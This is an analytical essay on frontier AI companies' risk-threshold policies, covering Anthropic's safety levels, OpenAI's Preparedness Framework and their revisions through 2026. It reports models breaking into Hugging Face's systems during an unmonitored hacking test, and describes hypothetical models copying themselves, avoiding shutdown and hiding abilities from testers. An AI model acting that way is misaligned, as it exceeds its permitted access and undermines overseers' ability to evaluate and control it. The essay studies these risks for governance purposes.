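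Campos's main complaint was that the policies set no limits on the likelihood of harm. Anthropic wrote that a model at ASL-3, the next tier of danger above its current models, was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" if it tried to copy itself. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and that the first two would be alarming. If the unlikely event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. He made a similar point about a bioweapons threshold suggested by ARC Evals, under which a model would be too dangerous if it could make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective as specialists with PhDs. He asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them, a question that can't be answered without a stated level of acceptable harm.

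He also objected that the policies had no systematic way to find risks. Nuclear accidents have often surprised the engineers involved, and he saw no process for catching similar surprises, such as abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and several gave figures above 1%, some as high as 5%. This was an informal survey of an unstated number of people, who may well have shared his concerns, so the figures are weak evidence about the actual risk. They do show that informed people could read Anthropic's policy and disagree widely about how much danger it permitted.

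His third complaint was about the "white knight clause", which lets a company that considers itself responsible press ahead because less responsible rivals are doing so. He argued that every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so the exception could cancel the commitment. Anthropic's version was narrow. It would consider "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. It would consult governments first and make its case public as far as possible. Campos acknowledged that this was weaker than the option in the ARC Evals template, but Anthropic would still decide when an emergency had begun.

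To show what was missing, he compared the template with ISO 31000:

| Part of a scaling policy | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous abilities | Criteria for how much risk, and what type, the organisation may take | A scale of likelihood, and a reason to believe that a model passing the tests is safe |
| Protections and tests | Analysis of causes, likelihoods, consequences and controls, compared with the criteria | A systematic search for risks |
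| Pausing if protections are not ready | A treatment plan with actions, resources and people responsible | A risk limit showing when the protections are good enough |
| Accountability | Monitoring, recording and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before release |

The comparison is fair about what the policies lacked, but it makes ISO 31000 look stricter than it is. The standard lets an organisation set its own criteria and knowingly keep a risk, or even increase one to pursue an opportunity. A company could therefore have followed it and still set a very high limit on acceptable risk. Campos himself reported that most people working on European standards considered ISO's guidance weak.

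The nuclear industry is a better model for what he wanted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires that a reactor design have a theoretical chance of core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year. American utilities ask for 1 in 100,000, and the best plants in operation achieve about 1 in a million. Core damage does not always cause mass death. The reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979 without directly killing anyone. The nuclear target is therefore a limit on a warning event, much like Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous abilities, except that the regulator attached a frequency to it.

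One of the ASL-3 thresholds in Anthropic's policy was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks related to self-replication. This is easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, but Anthropic did not connect it to any amount of expected harm. Anthropic also promised to forecast internally, before each training run, how likely the model was to reach the next ASL, but it described these forecasts as information for executives and the board rather than hard commitments.

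### The replies

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, replied in the comments. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient and found the post frustrating because, in his view, nobody disputed that. He thought the more important question was whether adopting them would make stronger regulation easier or harder to pass later, and he believed it would make it easier. He expected many more opportunities to legislate as AI's economic impact grew, but Campos doubted there would be time.

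Hubinger's view has held up better on that point, since California and the European Union now have rules for the most advanced models. It is much less clear that voluntary policies helped lead to these rules, or that the rules are strict enough to satisfy Campos.

Hubinger had also partly answered the complaint about incomplete lists. He expected most dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so a company that measured a few of them would notice when a model was becoming dangerous in general. If he is right, a short list of tests is less of a problem than it seems. However, this only helps with risks that grow with a model's abilities. Even for those risks, a company could not tell from a general warning whether to strengthen its defences against thieves or against the model itself.

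Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of these policies with ARC Evals, defended them the same month. He put the probability that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%", and estimated that very good policies, properly implemented, might reduce the overall risk about tenfold. But he described Anthropic's tests as extremely rough, wanted a clearer link between them and actual risk, and accepted that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction could not reasonably be called responsible. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

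Neither man really answered the complaint about likelihoods. The best answer is that the figures Campos wanted might not mean much. Koessler and Schuett note that an AI catastrophe has never happened and would probably not happen twice, so there is no record for calculating a rate. Campos anticipated this objection, arguing that nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s and learned to make estimates by practising. But those engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed and combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant. No comparable data exist for the steps by which a language model might contribute to an epidemic.

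*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), a review of ways to estimate existential risks, gives some support to both sides. It recommended wider use of the Delphi technique and similar methods, but also found that people in the field often cited badly made estimates even when better ones existed.

Campos was right that a company should say how much risk it is willing to impose on others, because otherwise the public cannot object to the amount. But stating a number does little to make the company accountable if its own staff also produce the estimate they compare with it. He seems to have recognised this, since he proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to assess ASL-3 systems and publish its methods, which could have begun in 2023 without perfect estimates.

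### A worked example

In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed specific thresholds in *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024). It took them from limits used in other industries for accidents with many deaths. For events killing 1,000 people or more, the maximum tolerated frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 per year, set by the UK's Health and Safety Executive in 1991, to 1 in 10 billion per year, for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. The UK regulator later made its limit ten times stricter. Risks that regulators consider broadly acceptable are generally about 100 times lower than the maximum they tolerate.

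Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested classifying a model as ASL-4, the tier above ASL-3, when its risk exceeded a figure chosen from the maximum range. The ASL-3 threshold would be 100 times lower. At the most permissive end of the range, the annual thresholds would be 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4 and 1 in a million for ASL-3. Both thresholds apply to the risk before the company adds protections.

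Campos wanted forecasters to estimate the chance that someone would steal an ASL-3 model and then the chance that the thief would misuse it. The figures below are invented to show how such a calculation works, and assume ordinary company security:

| Step | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights in a given year | 20% |
| If so, the model reaches a group that uses it to attempt a mass-casualty attack | 5% |
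| If so, the attack kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without the model | 3% |
| All three happen | 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000 |

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.05 by 0.03 gives 0.0003, which is three times the ASL-4 threshold and 300 times the ASL-3 threshold. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is estimated assuming that the previous step has happened. The second probability, for example, depends on who steals the model, because a government may guard it carefully.

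Each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 per year, if all are too high, to about 1 in 120, if all are too low. This whole range is above the ASL-3 line, but the ASL-4 line falls inside it. A very rough estimate can therefore settle one decision even if it is useless for another, and this is a better reason to attempt the calculation than confidence in the exact answer.

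Suppose the company then improves its security and cuts the chance of theft to 2%. The model stays in the same tier, because the tiers don't account for protections, but the remaining risk falls to 3 in 100,000. That would meet the British limit of 1991 but not the stricter one that replaced it. The figure also covers only theft, so the company would have to add the risks from customers misusing the model and from accidents.

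Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought Anthropic's thresholds were probably looser than these. Anthropic's early idea for ASL-4 included a model becoming the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. One study put the existing chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths above 1% a year, which is 100 times the researchers' most permissive limit. A relative threshold like this also rises with the background risk. If that risk rose to 10%, the company could let the risk from AI rise to 10% before reaching ASL-4. However, Anthropic had only sketched this threshold, and it suggested an alternative based on whether an unprotected model could cause millions of deaths.

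### Whether the gap narrowed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers made progress on methods, but companies did not adopt numerical limits on risk. The most complete proposal, by Campos and five co-authors, starts with a risk tolerance, ideally set by a regulator, and translates it into two measurements. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, for instance through a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator tracks the protection, for instance through how often users defeat the safeguards. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching one, and if it can't, the company stops development until it can.

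One fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of them, the company must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To justify such a link, a Delphi panel of experts could work out which tasks a model would need to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a major company by ten percentage points. This addresses the complaint that test scores had no stated connection to harm.

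The framework is also meant to address incomplete lists of risks. Developers would start from published catalogues and could drop a risk only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or did not apply. They would then have testers probe the model without restricting them to known categories. This procedure is much more specific than OpenAI's promise to look for unknown unknowns, although testing cannot prove that every risk has been found.

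Campos and colleagues admit that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given protection keeps risk below the limit, so this central step in their system still depends on expert judgment. Another of their illustrative tolerances is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which is far more permissive than the aviation and nuclear targets they use as models.

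Structured forecasts of AI risks are now easier to find. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. However, a developer would need the annual risk from a particular model to compare with a threshold, and the study does not give this. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found unsolved problems at every stage of frontier AI risk management. They judged that developers' practices often fitted poorly with established frameworks or could even undermine them.

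Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the commitment to do this regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, though it said this situation had not yet arisen. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to a reckless rival only in an extreme emergency. Competition now shapes the ordinary terms of the policy, which is close to what Campos had feared.

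The same policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, estimate the risk that remains after its protections, and state whether the benefits justify that risk. If it relies on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must also set out the comparison with those models. These reports are much closer to the assessment Campos asked for in 2023, but the policy still sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

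## Capability thresholds and the protections tied to them

Anthropic and OpenAI based their 2023 policies on conditional rules. If a model shows a given ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it trains the model further or releases it. People who disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little if the ability never appears. This was much of the appeal of these rules, though they also let the companies avoid saying how likely a catastrophe was.

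The template came from ARC Evals, now called METR. It wanted a responsible scaling policy to have five components:

1. Limits: the observations that would show it was too dangerous to continue.
2. Protections: what the company needs in place to handle models up to that limit.
3. Evaluation: how it will catch early signs that a model is approaching the limit.
4. Response: whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limit and the protections are not ready.
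5. Accountability: how it will make sure that it keeps its promises, and how outsiders can check.

Limits and protections make up the rule. Evaluation, response and accountability are meant to ensure that the company notices when the rule applies and follows it.

### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter handling for more dangerous organisms. A model at one level also needs all the measures from the levels below.

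| Level | What the model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe (a chess program, or a language model from 2018) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable, or adds too little to a search engine, to be of real use | Protect the weights against opportunistic thieves; test for signs of ASL-3 | Follow current good practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
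| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or has low-level autonomous abilities | Make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; test for signs of ASL-4 | Have experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model; detect misuse automatically |
| ASL-4 | To be defined later | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2 and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. The company saw a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3.

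A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe (misuse), or if it succeeds at 50% of a set of tasks that test the basic skills for acquiring resources and surviving without human help (autonomy). Anthropic ran these tasks on the assumption that nobody was trying to stop the model, which makes them easier than surviving in the real world.

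Anthropic also classed a model as ASL-3 if it could meet either condition after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost, such as fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or connecting it to tools. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this covered any ability a thief could add for under $1 million. Anthropic thought that someone could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals within that budget. Refusals therefore couldn't keep a model out of ASL-3, because the level depended on what the model knew and was able to do.

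The autonomy condition is quite precise once the tasks are fixed, but the misuse condition is imprecise because nobody can say exactly when an increase in risk becomes "substantial". Anthropic did specify that the model should be compared with search engines, textbooks and other sources available at the time. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline to prevent a race to the bottom in which each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to someone else's. A model could later drop to a lower level if, for example, society's defences against biological attack improved.

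Anthropic first worked on detailed tests for misuse involving biological weapons, and was still developing these tests with outside experts when it published the policy. Tests for other kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, were to follow.

### Containment and deployment

Anthropic's scheme includes containment measures because merely having a model is dangerous, since someone could steal it or it could escape. Its deployment measures address the danger of using the model, and they apply to Anthropic's staff as well as its customers.

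If a partly trained model gave reliable help with a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security before training it further, even if it had no plans to sell it. Safeguards such as refusals would not help if the model were stolen, because the thief could remove them.

Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have experts attack the complete system, with its refusals and misuse detection switched on, to try to get help that significantly enabled a catastrophe. If they failed, and the other deployment measures were ready, Anthropic could release the model. It would still be classified as ASL-3 because the underlying knowledge would remain in the model.

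This division is sensible because a company that looked only at the finished product could conclude that a well-behaved model needed no special security. If it looked only at the underlying abilities, it might never release anything useful.

### Why Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 because nobody had built a model at that level and it expected any definition to be out of date soon. Biosafety levels, by contrast, classify organisms that already exist. Anthropic compared defining the levels to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define each level before it first trained a model at the level below. It would therefore have to define ASL-4, and write tests for ASL-4 warning signs, before it continued training a model that had set off the ASL-3 tests.

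Anthropic did offer some early guesses about ASL-4. Besides the national security criterion discussed earlier, it suggested that an ASL-4 model might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Alternatively, the model's weights might greatly help a malicious group trying to develop AI. Anthropic also expected such a model to be hard to test, because it might understand enough about its situation to hide its abilities, and a large group of models working together might have abilities that no single one showed.

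Waiting to define ASL-4 meant that the company would set the limit when it already had a strong model and strong commercial reasons to keep going. A threshold is most credible when its author doesn't yet know which product it will delay. But a detailed definition written in 2023 might have been wrong, and a company can abandon a bad rule more easily than a good one.

### OpenAI's four categories and four levels

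OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) went further in one respect by defining every level at the start. It rated models separately as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A bad rating in any one category was enough to trigger restrictions.

The cybersecurity scale is an example of this. An exploit uses a software flaw to attack a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. Hardened targets are systems with strong defences.

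| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps with things like translation and data analysis, but cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | These skills are useful to attackers but not very specialised |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Skilled attackers are scarce, so speeding them up means more or better attacks |
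| High | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Exploits like these are rare, and attackers of many skill levels could use them |
| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity across all software projects without human help, or devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A single attacker could cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems |

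The other scales followed the same pattern. In persuasion, a model rated low could write something about as convincing as a poor article, and one rated critical could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In CBRN, a model was rated high if it could help someone with an introductory biology course create a known threat. In autonomy, a model that could rent a server or complete a freelance job was rated only medium. A model was rated critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, break out of OpenAI's security or do AI research entirely by itself.

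OpenAI planned to rate each model twice with the same tests. The pre-mitigation rating was for the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible in the category. The post-mitigation rating was for the model with its safeguards. Three rules followed:

- If the pre-mitigation rating was high or critical, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft.
- It could release a model only if the post-mitigation rating was medium or below.
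- It could develop a model further only if the post-mitigation rating was high or below, although work to make the model safer could continue.

The rules also applied if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a level, since strong security takes time to build. For a model rated critical before mitigation, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start a task of that severity unless explicitly told to.

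OpenAI rated a model high-risk before safeguards if it could find valuable exploits by itself. OpenAI would then tighten its security, train the model to refuse such requests, add monitoring and run the tests again. If the protected version only made hackers somewhat faster, its rating fell to medium and OpenAI could release it. If the safeguards didn't work well enough, OpenAI could still try offering the model only to trusted customers, because it counted restricted access as a possible mitigation, so the ban on releasing high-risk models was not absolute. The medium level was also fairly permissive, since it allowed the public release of a model that made attackers twice as productive.

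OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. It published a scorecard only as an illustration, so the document did not show how OpenAI judged GPT-4. The sample ratings were low for cybersecurity and CBRN and medium for persuasion and autonomy, falling to low after safeguards. The test results behind them were placeholders such as "X% vs Y%". The sample also rated "unknown unknowns" as low, though it is hard to imagine what evidence could support a rating for risks nobody has identified.

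### How the two sets of thresholds compared

OpenAI's thresholds were more extensive than Anthropic's. Anthropic had no threshold for persuasion, and in 2023 it had only a general misuse condition for cyberattacks, while OpenAI had four defined levels. OpenAI also set a threshold beyond the next generation of models, a step Anthropic had postponed.

Neither company was consistently more precise. Anthropic's 50% was the clearest number in either policy, and its 1% allowance set how much effort testers should assume from an attacker. OpenAI described dangerous abilities more concretely, but some of its descriptions were impossible to test as written. For example, no tester could confirm that a model could break "all software projects". If that definition is read literally, a model could in practice reach critical only by the other route, carrying out a novel attack when given a general goal.

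The companies also set their thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's scale would rate a model as medium if it helped trained biologists create a known biological weapon more easily but was no use to beginners, and the company could release it without reducing the risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the same model might have been ASL-3, depending on how much help counted as substantial. The thresholds differed more for self-replication. Anthropic required stronger security once a model completed half the basic tasks in the laboratory, whereas OpenAI reserved its critical rating for a model that could survive in the wild.

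Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a generally favourable review from December 2023. He thought the "critical" thresholds and the "high" threshold for autonomy were set too high. He also found the framework very vague in places and thought it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

Anthropic could replace its own test if it concluded the test had been too cautious, and OpenAI's leadership had the final say on ratings unless the board overruled it. This discretion matters more in borderline cases, which turned out to be common, than in obvious ones.

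### OpenAI's revision of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four levels with two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the low and medium levels had played no operational part in the company's work. OpenAI also changed the categories, and would now track only abilities whose risks were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria.

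Under OpenAI's updated framework, extraordinary powers of persuasion no longer barred a model from release. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, which may be true but could also be said of cyberattacks. In 2023 OpenAI had described persuasion at the critical level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and its definition of severe harm had hardly changed since. Persuasion probably no longer qualified because the framework required harm to be immediate or irremediable, and opinions usually shift slowly.

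The word "Critical" also changed its meaning, and not always in the same direction:

| Area | Critical in 2023 | Critical in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Zero-day exploits across all software projects, or a novel attack from a general goal | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or a novel attack from a general goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | An expert can create a highly dangerous new threat, anyone can create a known one, or the model can complete the whole process itself | Same, but without the part about anyone creating a known threat |
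| AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a way to halve the computing power needed | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Self-replication | Survives and copies itself with minimal instruction, or breaks out of OpenAI's security | No level; OpenAI moved it to a list of topics for research |
| Persuasion | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No level |

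The cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach and possible to test, while the threshold for AI research became much harder to reach. A model that let a complete beginner make a known biological weapon would have been rated Critical in 2023 but could be rated only High in 2025. Comparisons of ratings from different years have to account for these changes.

OpenAI also changed the consequences. Instead of a second rating of medium, a High model now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, a standard that leaves more to judgment. For Critical models, the text said more bluntly than before that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

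Another clause let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

### What became of Anthropic's levels

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025. Nine months later, in an unusually frank assessment of how the thresholds had worked, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ASL-3 requirements had pushed it to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost. Classifiers are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, in this case for help with chemical and biological weapons. The policy therefore changed what the company did, which is the main thing a voluntary rule can be expected to do.

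The thresholds were much less useful as clear lines. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

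When test results were uncertain, Anthropic applied the protections anyway. This works if the protections are affordable, as they were for ASL-3. It works less well at higher levels, where a company might have to spend enormous sums, or stop work, because of a danger it cannot demonstrate. Anthropic said that the highest security standard devised by RAND, a research organisation, was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results were weak evidence that action was needed.

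In February 2026, Anthropic still described ASL-4 and higher levels as largely undefined. This seems inconsistent with its original promise to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, although it had revised the policy several times by then.

The third version of the policy mostly gave up on fixed levels. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic lists four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons.
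- It can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new ones.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, with AI research as the first field that Anthropic will test.

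Cyberattacks and self-replication no longer have their own thresholds. The threshold for AI research is now far more exact than the 2023 guess. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

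Anthropic now sets out one version of the protections that it plans to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and a more ambitious version that it recommends to the whole industry. For new biological weapons, for example, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but the security it recommends would probably need to be considerably stronger. It does not promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors do not. It has made some commitments that depend on its competitors. Under one, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

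So the "if" has become clearer in places, while the "then" has become weaker.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had cyber abilities at its highest threshold, Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold, the first model to do so.

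Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

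OpenAI's 2025 rewording of an untestable threshold probably made the difference between a Critical rating and a High one. The original wording required exploits in all software projects. These results, against a browser and an operating system, fall far short of that and match the 2023 description of High quite closely. OpenAI could have based the Critical rating on the other condition, a novel attack from a general goal, which it never reworded. But its summary of the finding refers to exploits across many well-protected systems, which is the condition it relaxed in 2025.

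On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant share of its work with Astra. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

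OpenAI slowed down only partly because of the threshold. The two-week pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated. The incident makes it impossible to tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the Critical finding alone.

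It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It had not written the standard in advance, so it was working out the safeguards when it already had a model that needed them. Anthropic had run into the same problem with ASL-4. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the revision of its framework as forthcoming.

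OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then expand access for people defending computer systems. The general version would refuse more requests and have monitors that could stop it mid-task. On a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the other safeguards to catch the rest. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together sufficiently minimised the risk. The 2023 rules would have required a more specific finding that the model, with its safeguards in place, posed no more than medium risk.

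The Hugging Face incident is more troubling for thresholds in general. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, and the break-in happened during testing, before the protections for released products applied. OpenAI believes those protections would have prevented it. Nobody was monitoring the unreleased model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Protections tied to a model's capabilities fail when the company misjudges those capabilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, even without a Critical rating.

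## When models were tested during training and what an alarm required

OpenAI's models, including one it had not released, broke into Hugging Face during a test. A developer that checked for dangerous abilities only before a launch would have been too late to prevent such an incident. It would also be too late if someone stole or misused a model still in training.

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and the developer usually teaches it to refuse dangerous requests afterwards. Someone who steals a copy between the two stages gets the knowledge without having to remove any refusal training. In 2023 Anthropic therefore applied its ASL-3 standard to any model that was dangerous at any stage of its training, so it had to test models during training.

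### Effective compute

A developer needs a measure of a model's progress to decide how often to test it. Anthropic used effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if nobody had improved the training techniques. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a method that makes each unit twice as effective, effective compute rises fourfold. Raw computing power doesn't account for such improvements in method, but it is a better measure than days of training, because a bigger cluster of computers reaches the same point sooner.

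Anthropic inferred a model's effective compute from its results. One measure it suggested was cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the old method needed 400 units of computing power to reach a loss of 1.9, and a new method needs only 200 (these figures are invented). The new model's effective compute is then 400 units.

This measure tracks gradual progress well but gives little indication of which abilities have improved. A model could become only slightly better at predicting text in general but much better at virology. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on material such as coding and science, which is closer to the abilities it feared, and called the problem an open research question.

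Better prompts or new tools can also make a model more capable without changing its loss. Anthropic's 2023 schedule therefore called for tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, as well as whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. The company thought more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute.

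### The arithmetic of the buffer

A model tested at intervals can reach a dangerous level of capability between two tests. To provide a safety buffer, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach that level.

The worst case is a model that narrowly avoids setting off the alarm. If its effective compute at that test is C, it would reach the feared level at about 6C. Anthropic tests the model again at 4C, when the alarm should go off. The remaining margin is 6C ÷ 4C = 1.5, so the company has to stop training or finish its protections before effective compute grows by another 50%. In most cases the margin would be larger. If the earlier test had been at 0.5C, for example, the next would come at 2C and leave a margin of 3.

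One missed alarm uses up the margin. If the testers fail to notice at 4C that the model has become dangerous, the next test triggered by compute comes at 16C, about 2.7 times the feared level. The test held every three months might catch the danger earlier, but only if it came in time.

An unnoticed improvement in technique can do the same. If someone discovers a way of prompting that is equivalent to 1.6 times as much computing power, a model at 4C performs like one at 6.4C and has passed the feared level without further training. Anthropic later estimated informally that improvements made after pretraining had been equivalent to about tripling computing power each year. At that rate, three months of improvements are equivalent to a factor of 1.3 (the fourth root of 3), which takes a model from 4C to about 5.3C, still narrowly inside the buffer.

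The same margin also had to cover the time spent on testing, since Anthropic intended to continue training during the tests. If a run uses computing power at a steady rate and reaches 4C on day 60, it reaches 6C on day 90, which gives the testers 30 days. Anthropic warned that serious tests could take a long time, because they would probably involve fine-tuning the model first.

The size of the buffer was a judgment: it had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests, but nothing else in the policy explains why Anthropic chose six rather than five or ten. For the autonomy tests, Anthropic implemented the buffer by setting a pass mark of 50% of the tasks, which it considered conservative. It gave no evidence that a model at this mark would need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If the true figure was only three, a model just under the alarm at C would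 already be dangerous by the next test.

Tests on a partly trained model are also less reliable than tests on a finished one. The model may not yet have had the fine-tuning that teaches it to follow instructions, so it can fail at a task despite having the necessary knowledge. Its abilities may also grow unevenly during training. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning before these tests and relied on the buffer to cover what the tests missed. The buffer, which could shrink to 1.5, was therefore supposed to cover slow tests, better techniques and the errors of testing an unfinished model.

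### OpenAI's shorter interval

OpenAI planned to test often enough to catch any significant change in a model's abilities, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It did not state a buffer. The table shows how its testing interval would have worked with Anthropic's buffer, again starting from a model just under the alarm at C, with the feared level at 6C.

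| | Anthropic (test at every 4x) | OpenAI's interval (2x) with Anthropic's buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Next test | 4C, leaving a margin of 1.5 | 2C, leaving a margin of 3 |
| Next test after one missed alarm | 16C, or 2.7 times the feared level | 4C, leaving a margin of 1.5 |
| Next test after two missed alarms | 64C, or 10.7 times the feared level | 8C, or 1.3 times the feared level |

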